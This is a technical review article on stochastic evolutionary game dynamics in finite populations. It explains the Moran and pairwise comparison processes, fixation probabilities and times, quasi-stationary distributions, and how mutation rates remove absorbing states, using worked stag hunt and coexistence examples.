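# Mutation rates and finite-size effects in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics

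## How do strategies spread in a finite population?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. A *strategy* is a fixed way of acting, such as cooperating or defecting, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how well an individual does in encounters with others. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach into biology in the 1970s, where payoff means reproductive success. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) also describes a cultural interpretation, in which people imitate others who are doing well. In both cases, successful strategies become more common without anyone having to reason about the game.

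The older theory treats the population as infinitely large, which removes chance. Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics assumes a finite number of individuals, N, so chance can eliminate a strategy. If individuals only copy one another, a lost strategy cannot return. Modellers therefore often add mutation. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, an updating individual adopts a random strategy instead of copying. Much of the theory concerns how a population's long-run behaviour depends on μ and N.

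In models without mutation, a population that reaches a single strategy never changes again, and chance can decide which strategy that is. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, studied 20 individuals playing a stag hunt, a game in which it is better to cooperate among cooperators and to defect among defectors. With 11 cooperators and 9 defectors, both strategies earn the same payoff, and runs from this starting point can end with either 20 cooperators or 20 defectors. At a moderate strength of selection (β = 0.1 in the notation below), their formula gives each outcome a chance of almost exactly one half. The chance of universal cooperation is about 67% when the population starts with 12 cooperators and about 33% when it starts with 10.

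### States and payoffs

In a *well-mixed* population, where all pairs of individuals are equally likely to meet, the two strategies, A and B, can be tracked by counting the individuals who play A. This number, i, is the *population state* and runs from 0 to N. The models below are *Markov chains*, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. If one individual updates at a time, i changes by at most one per step, so the population performs a random walk along a line of N + 1 sites.

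With more strategies, the state includes the number of individuals playing each one, and the number of possible states grows quickly. *Analysis of these models*, a textbook chapter on simulating such models, gives 167,668,501 states for 1,000 individuals and four strategies.

A *payoff matrix* lists what each strategy earns in a single encounter:

| | against A | against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A earns | a | b |
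| B earns | c | d |

Nobody plays against themselves. An A player therefore has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 play A and N − i play B. A B player can meet i A players and N − i − 1 other B players. The average payoffs are

π_A(i) = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

π_B(i) = [c·i + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

In the stag hunt above, a cooperator earns 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 3 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. In a population of 20 with 11 cooperators, each cooperator meets 10 other cooperators and 9 defectors, and each defector meets 11 cooperators and 8 other defectors, so both earn a total of 49. In an infinite population, the two strategies would break even at exactly half cooperators, which corresponds to 10 in 20. The break-even point here is one individual higher because individuals don't play against themselves. This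 is a *finite-size effect*, a result that arises because the population is small and disappears as N grows. A difference of one individual would be negligible in a population of 20,000.

### Two rules for copying

Payoffs alone do not move the population. A model also needs an update rule, and two rules recur throughout this literature.

The *Moran process* comes from population genetics. One step goes as follows:

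1. Each individual's payoff π determines its *fitness* f, a positive number that grows with payoff. One common choice is f = exp(βπ).
2. One individual reproduces. The probability that it is a particular individual is proportional to that individual's fitness.
3. The offspring, an exact copy of its parent, replaces an individual picked uniformly at random.

The parameter β is the *selection intensity*. At β = 0 all individuals have the same fitness whatever their payoffs, so strategy frequencies change by chance alone, which biologists call *neutral drift*. As β grows, differences in payoff have a larger effect on fitness. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, compare step 2 to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger fields. They use the exponential form of fitness because it stays positive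 whatever the payoffs. A linear form, such as 1 + βπ, becomes negative if payoffs are negative and β is too large.

For the number of A players to rise, an A player has to reproduce and a B player has to make way. The probabilities of a rise and a fall are therefore

T⁺(i) = [i·f_A / (i·f_A + (N − i)·f_B)] · (N − i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(N − i)·f_B / (i·f_A + (N − i)·f_B)] · i/N

This is a natural description of birth and death but a less natural one of learning, because the individual in step 3 has no choice. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) point out in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that the process has no step in which a player decides whether to accept the new strategy. This can be a defect when individuals differ and a strategy that benefits one does not benefit another.

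*Pairwise comparison* builds the decision in:

1. Pick one individual at random, the one who may change strategy.
2. Pick another at random as a role model.
3. The first individual compares the two payoffs and copies the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_role − π_self)]). Otherwise it keeps its own.

The expression in step 3 is the Fermi function from statistical physics, where β is an inverse temperature. If the payoffs are equal or β = 0, the probability of copying is one half. If β is very large, individuals almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less. At any finite β they sometimes copy a worse strategy, and in a small population those mistakes can determine the outcome.

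The stag hunt shows how weakly selection can favour a strategy. With 12 cooperators, a cooperator's total payoff is 52 and a defector's is 50. At β = 0.1, a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.55, and a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.45. The number of cooperators then rises with probability 0.132 in one step and falls with probability 0.108. It stays the same in the other 76% of steps, either because the two individuals already play the same strategy (52%) or because they differ but the one looking keeps its own (24%). Selection favours cooperation here, but a few chance steps in the other direction can easily cancel its effect, so two runs from the same start can diverge.

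(A warning about comparing values of β across papers: Traulsen and colleagues add up payoffs over all partners in this example, where the formulas above take averages. With 20 individuals, β = 0.1 on summed payoffs has the same effect as β = 1.9 on averages.)

Under both pairwise comparison and the Moran process with exponential fitness, the probability that the number of A players falls in one step, divided by the probability that it rises, is exp[−β(π_A − π_B)]. Each strategy therefore has the same chance of taking over the population under either rule. The rules differ only in how often a step leaves the population unchanged.

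### Why a uniform population stays uniform

When i = N, everyone plays A. Under the Moran process, every possible parent is an A player, so every offspring is too. Under pairwise comparison, every role model is an A player, so copying one changes nothing. The same argument applies at i = 0. In the formulas, T⁺ and T⁻ both contain the factors i and N − i, so both are zero at i = 0 and i = N.

A population is in a *monomorphic state* when everyone uses the same strategy, and a strategy reaches *fixation* when it spreads to the whole population. An *absorbing state* is one that the process can never leave. Under pure copying, a strategy that loses its last user cannot return, because nobody is left to copy it from. Every monomorphic state is therefore absorbing, whatever the payoffs, including one in which everybody is worse off than they could be. With three or more strategies, the population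 can also lose one permanently while the others remain in use.

*Analysis of these models* gives an example with ten agents playing a coordination game that pays 2 if both choose the good strategy, 1 if both choose the poor one and 0 if they differ. At each step, one agent observes another and copies it if the other did better in its latest match. The table of transition probabilities shows that once everybody plays the same strategy, the population stays that way. A lone user of the good strategy has no one to coordinate with, so the number of users falls to zero with probability 0.089 per step and cannot rise.

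At finite β, a population in any mixed state has a positive probability of moving step by step in one direction until everyone plays the same strategy. Given unlimited time, it is therefore certain to reach such a state and stay there. How long this takes depends heavily on the game.

Copying creates these dead ends, and finite size alone is not enough. Foster and colleagues compare the two rules above with two that involve no copying. Under *aspiration dynamics*, an individual judges its payoff against a target level. Under *introspection dynamics*, it considers what another strategy would have earned it. A population in which everyone defects can still leave that state, because an individual can start cooperating without seeing anyone else cooperate. These processes are *ergodic* even without mutation, meaning that their long-run time averages do not depend on where they started. The Moran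 and pairwise comparison rules are ergodic only if the modeller adds mutation.

### The infinite population

The classical model of evolutionary games, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, has no such dead ends for a population that starts out mixed. It is the *replicator equation*. Let x_k be the fraction of the population that plays strategy k, π_k that strategy's payoff and ⟨π⟩ the average payoff in the population. Then

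dx_k/dt = x_k (π_k − ⟨π⟩)

A strategy that earns more than average grows, and one that earns less shrinks. With two strategies, and x for the fraction playing A, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d]

A strategy that is absent stays absent here too, since the right-hand side is zero when x = 0. A declining strategy approaches zero frequency without reaching it, because its rate of decline is proportional to its frequency and so slows as the strategy becomes rare.

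Traulsen and Hauert give an exact solution for the donation game (defined below). The fraction of cooperators at time t is x₀/[x₀ + (1 − x₀)·exp(cost·t)], where x₀ is the initial fraction. If x₀ is one half and the cost is 1, the fraction after ten units of time is about 0.000045. In a population of 1,000, that would be less than a twentieth of one cooperator, but a real count has to be a whole number.

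Traulsen and colleagues approximate pairwise comparison in a large population by a differential equation with a deterministic term, which comes from selection, and a noise term proportional to √(x(1 − x)/N). As N grows, the noise vanishes, and under weak selection the equation becomes the replicator equation, up to a rescaling of time. This noise-free approximation is good for a large population over a limited time. It is a poor guide to the long-run behavior of a population of fixed size, because even weak noise can eventually have large effects.

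Accounting for finite population size can overturn a practical conclusion, such as whether harsher penalties reduce crime. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may look for them. At the classical equilibrium, the crime rate does not depend on the size of the penalty, and in infinite populations crime and inspection cycle around that equilibrium forever. In finite populations whose members imitate one another, the cycling eventually stops at an absorbing state, where all citizens behave alike and all inspectors behave alike. Higher penalties make it more likely that crime has disappeared in that state. This result assumes that nobody tries crime again once it has died out.

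### The games

Any game with two strategies, ties aside, falls into one of three classes, according to how A and B compare when each is common.

In a *dominance game*, one strategy earns more whatever the others do. A dominates B if a > c and b > d. Under the replicator equation, A then takes over from any mixed start. The standard example is the *donation game*, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator bears a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, while a defector bears no cost and gives no benefit. Defectors earn more in every mixture, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. In a finite population, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators is the cost plus benefit/(N − 1). The extra term arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift.

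In a *coordination game*, such as the stag hunt, each strategy earns more than the other when it is common (a > c and d > b). Under the replicator equation, A takes over if its initial fraction exceeds (d − b)/(a − b − c + d), and B takes over if the fraction is smaller.

In a *coexistence game* each strategy does better when it is rare (a < c and b > d). Biologists call it the hawk-dove game, and work on cooperation often calls it the snowdrift game. The best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner. The same fraction, (d − b)/(a − b − c + d), is here a stable mixture to which an infinite population returns after any disturbance. A finite population of copiers tends to stay near that mixture, often for a very long time, but it too ends with a single strategy.

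*Rock-paper-scissors* has three strategies, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the other. Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss pays −s. Under the replicator equation, the frequencies converge to one third each if s < 1, cycle around that point forever if s = 1, and spiral away from it if s > 1.

The *optional public goods game*, a model of cooperation, produces a similar cycle. Groups of n individuals form at random. Cooperators each contribute 1 to a common pool, defectors contribute nothing, and the pool is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all who take part. *Loners* stay out and receive a fixed payoff σ. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review of such models, sets σ between 0 and r − 1, so staying out is better than joining a group of defectors but worse than joining a group of cooperators. If only one member of the group wants to take part,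 the game does not take place and that individual also receives σ.

The cycle depends on how many players take part. Let r = 3. Among five participants, each unit a cooperator contributes returns only 0.6 to that cooperator, so defectors do better and spread. Once defectors are common, the pool is nearly empty and loners do better than defectors. But when most players are loners, the few who take part often find themselves in pairs, where each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the contributor, so cooperating is worthwhile again. Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, found that voluntary participation keeps defectors from taking over and lets cooperators persist at substantial levels, though it does not make cooperation stable.

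## Why does a finite population lose strategies, and how fast?

The number of A players, i, moves up and down by chance until it reaches 0 or N, where it stays. Mathematicians call this an *exit problem*, in which a random walker on a line leaves at one end or the other, and the task is to find the probability of each exit and the time it takes. Both can be calculated exactly when there are two strategies.

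### The chance that one mutant takes over

Let φ(i) be the probability that A reaches fixation when i individuals play it. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. From any state in between, the next step leads down, nowhere or up, so

φ(i) = T⁻(i)·φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁺(i) − T⁻(i)]·φ(i) + T⁺(i)·φ(i + 1)

Rearranging this gives a rule for the gaps between neighbouring values:

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i)·[φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], where γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)

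The lowest gap is φ(1) itself, since φ(0) = 0. The next is γ(1)·φ(1), the one after that γ(1)·γ(2)·φ(1), and so on. The N gaps together span the distance from 0 to 1. Under the Moran process γ(j) is the fitness ratio f_B(j)/f_A(j), so a single A mutant takes over with probability

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πⱼ f_B(j)/f_A(j))

where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and j from 1 to k. If the strategies are neutral, every ratio is 1, the sum is N − 1, and φ(1) = 1/N. (Symmetry gives the same answer: one of the N individuals will turn out to be the source of everybody's strategy, and each is equally likely to be that one.) A neutral strategy with i users takes over with probability i/N. The value 1/N is the usual benchmark, and selection favours the replacement of B by A if φ(1) is larger.

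In the stag hunt of the previous section, with 20 individuals and β = 0.1 on summed payoffs, the formula gives a lone cooperator about a 3 in a million chance of taking over the population, and a lone defector about a 1.3 in 10,000 chance. Both are far below the neutral 1 in 20, because each strategy does worse than the other while it is rare.

Even a strategy that earns more than its rival in every mixture of the two often dies out when it starts as a single mutant. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, studied a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff. When A dominates B, the chance that one A mutant takes over tends to 1 − d/b as N grows, where b is A's payoff against B and d is B's payoff against itself. If b is 10% larger than d, about 91% of these mutants disappear, even in a large population. A new mutant meets almost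 only B players, so its fate depends on its advantage over them during the first few steps, when a little bad luck can eliminate it.

### How long fixation takes

The mean fixation time depends on which runs are averaged. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, distinguish two averages. The *unconditional* time is the mean time until the population is uniform again, whether the mutant takes over or dies out, while the *conditional* time includes only runs in which the mutant takes over.

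In the Moran process, a neutral mutant that reaches fixation takes an average of N(N − 1) steps to do so, which is the conditional time. With N = 100 that is 9,900 steps, or 99 generations, because the process passes through 99 intermediate numbers of mutants and spends an average of 100 steps at each. The unconditional time, which also includes mutants that die out, is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)). With N = 100 that is only 518 steps, or about five generations, because 99 mutants in 100 fail and most of those fail early. Under pairwise comparison both times double, since an individual copies an equally successful role model only half the time.

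Antal and Scheuring proved that in any two-strategy game, a single A mutant and a single B mutant take the same mean time to fix, if they fix, even when one is more likely to fix than the other. Their second proof compares each path with its reverse. If a path takes the number of A players from 1 to N, the reversed path is a way for a lone B mutant to take over, and it lasts equally long. The probabilities of the two paths always differ by the same factor, the product of all the T⁺ divided by the product of all the T⁻. Long and short paths therefore have the same relative weights in both directions, so the whole distribution of fixation times is the same, not only the mean.

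In the stag hunt, a lone defector is 45 times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator. In both cases, a successful takeover lasts about 243 steps on average, compared with 760 for a neutral mutant under the same rule. The rare successes are mostly quick because a mutant that lingers where selection opposes it will almost certainly disappear.

For large N, Antal and Scheuring found the following pattern.

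| Game | Chance that a lone mutant takes over | Mean time, given that it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 1/N for either strategy | N(N − 1) steps |
| Dominance | tends to a constant for the better strategy, falls exponentially with N for the worse one | of order N ln N |
| Coordination | falls exponentially with N for both | of order N ln N |
| Coexistence | generally tends to a constant for one strategy, falls exponentially with N for the other | grows exponentially with N |

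The N ln N comes from the two ends of the walk, where one strategy is rare. When only i individuals play the rarer strategy, a step changes their number with probability of order i/N, so each change takes about N/i steps. Summing N/i over all i gives roughly N ln N.

These statements apply to large populations, and small ones can behave differently. Altrock and Traulsen showed that under weak selection the conditional fixation time changes in proportion to −β(a − b − c + d). It can therefore rise with β even for a dominant strategy, if its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Under strong selection the time falls again. In *When the mean is not enough*, Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015) computed full distributions of fixation times for several games and found them broad and skewed, so the mean alone is a poor summary.

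### Why coexistence lasts so long

Consider a game that pays 1 to two players who choose different strategies and 0 to two who choose the same. Each strategy then does better when it is rare. With β = 1 and exponential fitness in the Moran process, the exact formula of Antal and Scheuring gives these mean times for a successful lone mutant:

| N | Neutral strategies | Coexistence game |
| --- | --- | --- |
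| 10 | 90 steps | about 200 steps |
| 50 | 2,450 steps | about 9 million steps |
| 100 | 9,900 steps | about 3 trillion steps |

In a population of 100, selection pushes the number of A players towards 50. With 40 A players, the population is 1.2 times as likely to gain one as to lose one. This ratio rises to 1.8 with 20 A players and 2.5 with 5. To lose A from the middle, the population must take 50 more downward steps than upward ones, and each further step down is less likely relative to a step up. The product of the odds of stepping down rather than up, taken from the middle to the edge, is about 1 in 56 billion. Most declines reverse early, and the population returns to near the middle.

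Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, turn this into a landscape. With x = i/N, they define its height as

ψ(x) = −∫₀ˣ ln[T⁺(y)/T⁻(y)] dy

Before fixation, the share of time the population spends near x is roughly proportional to exp[−Nψ(x)]. Selection moves the population downhill on ψ, as in the replicator equation, and only chance moves it uphill. In the example, ψ(x) = −βx(1 − x), a bowl of depth β/4 with its bottom at one half. N multiplies that depth in the exponent, so the time to climb out grows roughly as exp(βN/4), and at β = 1 every four extra individuals multiply it by about 2.7. In a coordination game, ψ is a hill with fixation at the bottom of each side, so a population that starts near the top soon moves down one side and reaches fixation.

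The long wait also occurs outside the Moran process. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, proved a similar result for a well-mixed population in which everyone updates at once and individuals copy only those who earn more. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the population settles quickly. In the snowdrift game, it quickly reaches a mixture of strategies and then generally stays near it for a time exponential in N.

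In a small population, however, a coexistence game does not always maintain both strategies for long. Antal and Scheuring examined payoffs b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1 with values of a below 3. As a approaches 3, B's advantage over a population of A players vanishes, and the fixation time starts to grow exponentially only at larger and larger N. Below that size, fixation can be even faster than in the neutral case.

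### Three effects of small numbers

Finite size has three separate consequences for strategy frequencies, and they shrink at very different rates as N grows.

Strategy frequencies fluctuate, but proportionally less in larger populations. In the coexistence game above, a population of 100 typically strays about 7 individuals (7%) from an even split, and a population of 10,000 strays about 71 (0.7%). For a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff, Zhou and Qian give the variance of x near a stable mixture as (bc − ad)/[N(a − b − c + d)²], so the typical deviation is of order 1/√N. The same scaling holds when population size varies. In *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025), the variance in the number of individuals playing each strategy is proportional to the environment's carrying capacity, the population it can support.

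A strategy can also go extinct by accident, although selection would preserve it or is indifferent to it. Two neutral strategies that start with 50 users each last about 69 generations on average. In the coexistence game the expected wait is some 20 generations for 10 individuals and 30 billion for 100, so here the effect disappears, for practical purposes, over a modest range of N. (Accidental extinction is a particular problem in cyclic games, where losing one strategy removes the check on another, and on lattices, where individuals copy only their neighbours.)

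Finally, an inferior strategy sometimes wins. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, point out that most runs of a prisoner's dilemma without mutation end with everyone defecting, but a few end with everyone cooperating. Cooperation wins less often as the population size N grows. In the donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1, at β = 0.1 on average payoffs and starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, cooperation takes over in 25% of runs with 20 individuals, in 0.6% with 100, and practically never with 1,000.

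A superior mutant often dies out in a population of any size because it starts as a single individual. This loss therefore isn't a finite-size effect, although it looks like one.

### What a simulation without mutation measures

In the stag hunt, a population that starts with 12 cooperators has a 67% chance of ending with only cooperators. If a modeller runs many simulations from this start until they stop changing, the average will be about 67% cooperation, although every run ends at either 0% or 100%. This average estimates the fixation probability φ(12), so it depends on the initial number of cooperators. Longer runs or more runs would not remove that dependence.

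If the modeller stops the runs before they have all reached fixation, the average mixes finished and unfinished runs. It then describes a transient phase and can depend on the stopping time as well as the initial state. The stopping time hardly matters in the coexistence game with N = 100, because the frequencies settle near one half within a modest number of generations and stay there for billions more. It matters more with neutral strategies, because the frequencies do not settle in this way and the share of uniform populations keeps rising.

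A modeller who wants to leave out mutation can report fixation probabilities, labelled as such. For two strategies, a formula gives them without simulation, which helps when the event has a probability of 3 in a million. With three or more strategies, the population no longer moves along a line, and the simple formula is not available. The main limitation of fixation probabilities is that each applies to a particular starting point, and the customary one, a single mutant, may not be the relevant one. They also don't show how long fixation takes. In the coexistence game with 100 individuals, a lone mutant has a 31% chance of eventually taking over, but the takeover needs 3 trillion steps, and an observer would see a mixture in the meantime.

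### The quasi-stationary distribution

The other option is to describe the population for as long as it remains mixed. The *quasi-stationary distribution* gives the probability of each mixed state, conditional on no strategy having gone extinct yet, once this conditional distribution has stopped changing. To compute it, write down the matrix of transition probabilities and delete the rows and columns of the absorbing states. If Q is the matrix that remains, the quasi-stationary distribution α is the list of probabilities that satisfies

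αQ = λα

where λ, the largest eigenvalue of Q, is the probability of surviving one more step. From this starting distribution the risk of extinction is the same at every step, so the mean time to extinction is 1/(1 − λ), as *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017) also notes for a model in which the whole population can die out.

For example, in a population of three individuals with two neutral strategies, the mixed states are i = 1 and i = 2. In each step of the Moran process, i rises by one with probability 2/9, falls by one with probability 2/9, and otherwise stays the same. By symmetry, α gives each mixed state probability 1/2. From each state, one of the two possible moves leads to extinction, so λ = 7/9 and the mean time to extinction is 4.5 steps.

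Faure and Schreiber (2014), in *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, applied the idea to evolutionary games in finite populations. In their model, N offspring replace all the parents at once, and each offspring's strategy is drawn at random, weighted by frequency and fitness. Their condition for all strategies to persist under weak selection is that, at every equilibrium with a strategy missing, a suitable weighted average of the strategies' growth rates is positive. With two strategies, this means the game is a coexistence game. When the condition holds, the quasi-stationary distribution stays away from the extinction states as N grows and concentrates on the attractors of the infinite-population dynamics, the mixtures or cycles that the dynamics return to after a disturbance. The expected time to extinction, starting from the quasi-stationary distribution,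 then grows exponentially with N.

*Fixation in large populations* (2014) observes that finite and infinite models differ most in the case of coexistence, where the finite model ends in fixation and the infinite model in a stable mixture. The two models are compatible because a finite population stays near the mixture for an exponentially long time before one strategy fixes. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) uses the quasi-stationary distribution to calculate fixation probabilities and times in such games. Because the population settles into the mixture first, these results do not depend on where it started, provided that neither strategy was too rare. The calculation needs the far tails of the distribution, which differ from those of a normal curve. Zhou and Qian show that this matters for the standard diffusion approximation, which treats the walk as continuous.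 The approximation gets the fluctuations near the mixture right but the exponent of the escape time wrong.

The quasi-stationary distribution is much less useful when extinction is fast. For neutral strategies in the Moran process, every number of mutants from 1 to N − 1 is equally likely under this distribution. For N = 100, the mean time to extinction is 5,000 steps starting from the distribution but only 518 starting from one mutant. The distribution therefore describes only the small minority of populations in which both strategies survive.

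The result can also depend on how extinction is excluded. Zhou and Qian use a *conditional stationary distribution*, obtained by blocking the last step to fixation so that the population always keeps at least one user of each strategy. In the coexistence game with 100 individuals, this makes almost no difference because the population hardly ever reaches that step. For neutral strategies, it makes a large difference. The probability of having i users of A becomes proportional to 1/[i(N − i)], so with N = 100 a population with a single A player is 25 times as likely as an even split. Zhou and Qian obtain the same distribution by letting a mutant appear with a small probability ε whenever the population is uniform, then discarding the time the population spent uniform. The resulting distribution does not depend on ε.

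## How does mutation remove the absorbing states?

Mutation lets a lost strategy return even when nobody is left to copy it from. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) add mutation to pairwise comparison, which they call the Fermi process. With probability μ, the individual chosen to update switches to the opposite strategy, whatever the payoffs. Otherwise, it either copies a role model or keeps its strategy, as before.

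Let g(i) be the probability, given by the Fermi function, that a B player copies an A player it looks at. An A player who looks at a B player then copies it with probability 1 − g(i). The probabilities that the number of A players rises or falls in one step are

T⁺(i) = ((N − i)/N) · [μ + (1 − μ)·g(i)·i/N]

T⁻(i) = (i/N) · [μ + (1 − μ)·(1 − g(i))·(N − i)/N]

The copying terms still vanish when everyone plays the same strategy, but the mutation terms don't. If nobody plays A, T⁺(0) = μ, and if everybody does, T⁻(N) = μ.

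### Why there is one long-run distribution

For every i below N, T⁺(i) is at least μ(N − i)/N, and for every i above 0, T⁻(i) is at least μi/N. Both bounds are positive, so the population can move from any state to any other in at most N steps. A Markov chain with this property is *irreducible*. A finite irreducible chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the process spends in each state, regardless of where it started.

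If the chain is also *aperiodic*, the probabilities at a single late moment settle down, as well as the averages over time. A periodic chain can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps greater than one, such as two. This chain is aperiodic when μ < 1, because a uniform population stays uniform for another step with probability 1 − μ. When μ = 1, every update is a switch and i alternates between odd and even, so the chain is periodic.

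Allen and Tarnita (2012), in *Measures of success in a class of evolutionary models*, proved ergodicity for a much wider class of two-strategy models, including populations on networks. In their models a mutant offspring takes each strategy with probability one half, so it may have the same strategy as its parent. To get from any arrangement of strategies to any other, they consider a series of N births that replaces everybody at least once, in which every newborn is a mutant with the strategy needed for the target arrangement. Each birth and each mutation has positive probability, so the whole series does too. Because the same number of steps connects every pair of arrangements, the chain is irreducible and aperiodic.

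This route is extremely unlikely. In a Moran process with ten individuals and μ = 0.01, a particular series of ten such births has a probability of about 10⁻³³. Real populations move between states mostly by copying, but the proof requires only a positive probability and gives no useful estimate of how long it takes to get from one state to another.

### The product formula

With two strategies, the stationary distribution has an exact formula. Because i moves along a line one step at a time, the population can't step up from j − 1 to j twice without stepping back down in between. In the long run, steps up and steps down across this gap are therefore equally frequent. If P(j) is the stationary probability of having j A players,

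P(j − 1)·T⁺(j − 1) = P(j)·T⁻(j)

Physicists call this condition *detailed balance*. Applying it repeatedly, starting from j = 1, gives

P(j) = P(0) · [T⁺(0)·T⁺(1)···T⁺(j − 1)] / [T⁻(1)·T⁻(2)···T⁻(j)]

The N + 1 probabilities must add up to 1, which determines P(0). The *abundance* of A, its average frequency in the stationary distribution, is the sum of (j/N)·P(j) over all j.

With three or more strategies the states no longer form a line, and in general one has to solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) does this for a three-strategy model in which a mutant switches to one of the other two strategies. Mutation replaces the model's three absorbing states with a single stationary distribution. A computer can easily solve for the 5,151 unknowns that arise with 100 individuals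 and three strategies. With 1,000 individuals and four strategies the system is far larger, and researchers usually run simulations instead.

### Two individuals

The smallest example is a population of two. Suppose that g(1) = 0.9, so that when the two individuals differ, a B player who looks at the A player copies it with probability 0.9, and an A player who looks at the B player copies it with probability 0.1. At μ = 0.01,

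T⁺(0) = T⁻(2) = 0.01

T⁺(1) = ½ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 × ½) = 0.22775

T⁻(1) = ½ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × ½) = 0.02975

Detailed balance gives P(0)/P(1) = 0.02975/0.01 = 2.975 and P(2)/P(1) = 0.22775/0.01 = 22.775. P(0), P(1) and P(2) are therefore in the ratio 2.975 : 1 : 22.775, and dividing each term by their sum, 26.75, gives the middle row below.

| Mutation rate | Both play B | One of each | Both play A | Abundance of A |
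| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ → 0 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |
| μ = 0.01 | 11.1% | 3.7% | 85.1% | 0.87 |
| μ = 0.1 | 17.1% | 23.5% | 59.4% | 0.71 |

At μ = 0.01, a uniform pair lasts 100 steps on average before a mutation makes it mixed, and a mixed pair lasts 3.9 steps on average before it becomes uniform again. The pair is therefore mixed for 3.9 of every 103.9 steps, or about 3.7% of the time.

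If a mutant could draw the strategy it already had, half of all mutations would change nothing, and A's abundance at μ = 0.1 would be 0.78 instead of 0.71. Mutation rates from two papers are therefore comparable only after correcting for any difference in how the papers define mutation.

The table's first row gives the limit as μ approaches 0, which differs from the result at μ = 0. Without mutation, two B players remain B players forever, so A's long-run frequency is 0. If they start as A players, it is 1. Allen and Tarnita point out that every mixture of the two uniform states is a stationary distribution when μ = 0. For any positive mutation rate, there is only one stationary distribution. It approaches the 90:10 split as μ falls (the next section gives the general result), so the long-run average jumps at μ = 0.

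### Ergodic does not mean fast

*Lock-in* means being stuck in one state, either for ever or for longer than the run lasts. Mutation rules out the permanent kind only.

In a population of N = 100 individuals with two neutral strategies and a mutation rate of μ = 10⁻⁵, a uniform state produces a mutant every 100,000 steps on average, or every 1,000 generations. Each neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/100, so it takes about 100 mutants for one to take over. Each uniform state therefore lasts about N/μ = 10⁷ steps, or 100,000 generations. Runs of that length have one switch on average, but more than a third have none.

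By symmetry, the abundance of each strategy is exactly one half. But if everyone starts out playing B, there is about a 90% chance that A never takes over during a run of 10,000 generations, and the average frequency of A in such a run is close to 0. Estimating the abundance from a single run with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take roughly 10 million generations. The product formula gives the abundance directly, and also shows that the population is mixed only 1% of the time.

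Selection can make the wait much longer. In the stag hunt of the earlier sections, with 20 individuals and μ = 10⁻⁵, cooperation takes about 1.7 billion generations to take over a population of defectors, while defection takes about 38 million to take over a population of cooperators. If many runs start with 12 cooperators, nearly all are uniform within a few dozen generations, and cooperation has won in about 67% of them, just as it would without mutation. The runs need tens of millions of generations to reach the stationary distribution, which has about 2% cooperation.

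Ashcroft and colleagues found the same two stages in a coordination game with 100 individuals, again with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵. The probabilities first approached the outcome of the process without mutation, which depends on the starting state, and then moved slowly towards the stationary distribution. A simulation that stops between the two stages measures fixation probabilities, even though it includes mutation.

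A higher mutation rate doesn't always make the process equilibrate quickly. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, studied the *mixing time*, the time a process needs to come within a set distance of its stationary distribution. They used populations of 100 and a mutation rate of 1/101, with mutants that can redraw their own strategy. In a coordination game, selection holds the population near a state where everyone plays the same strategy, and mutation alone can't carry it past the evenly mixed states. The mixing time grows exponentially with the population size N, and stronger selection lengthens it. In a coexistence game, selection pulls the population towards the same mixture from every start, so stronger selection shortens the mixing time. Without mutation, stronger selection has the opposite effect on fixation times in both games. A coexistence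 game that takes trillions of steps to reach fixation without mutation can therefore equilibrate quickly with it.

One can check whether simulation runs are long enough by starting them from different uniform populations and comparing their averages. If the averages differ, the runs are too short. Similar averages are weaker evidence that the runs are long enough, because all of them may have missed a rare event.

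### Absorption and fluctuation

Mutation removes the absorbing states, so extinction is no longer permanent, but the population still fluctuates randomly. In the coexistence game of the previous section, with 100 individuals and β = 1, mutation barely changes the size of these fluctuations. The typical deviation from an even split is 7.1 individuals without mutation and 6.9 under pairwise comparison with μ = 0.01.

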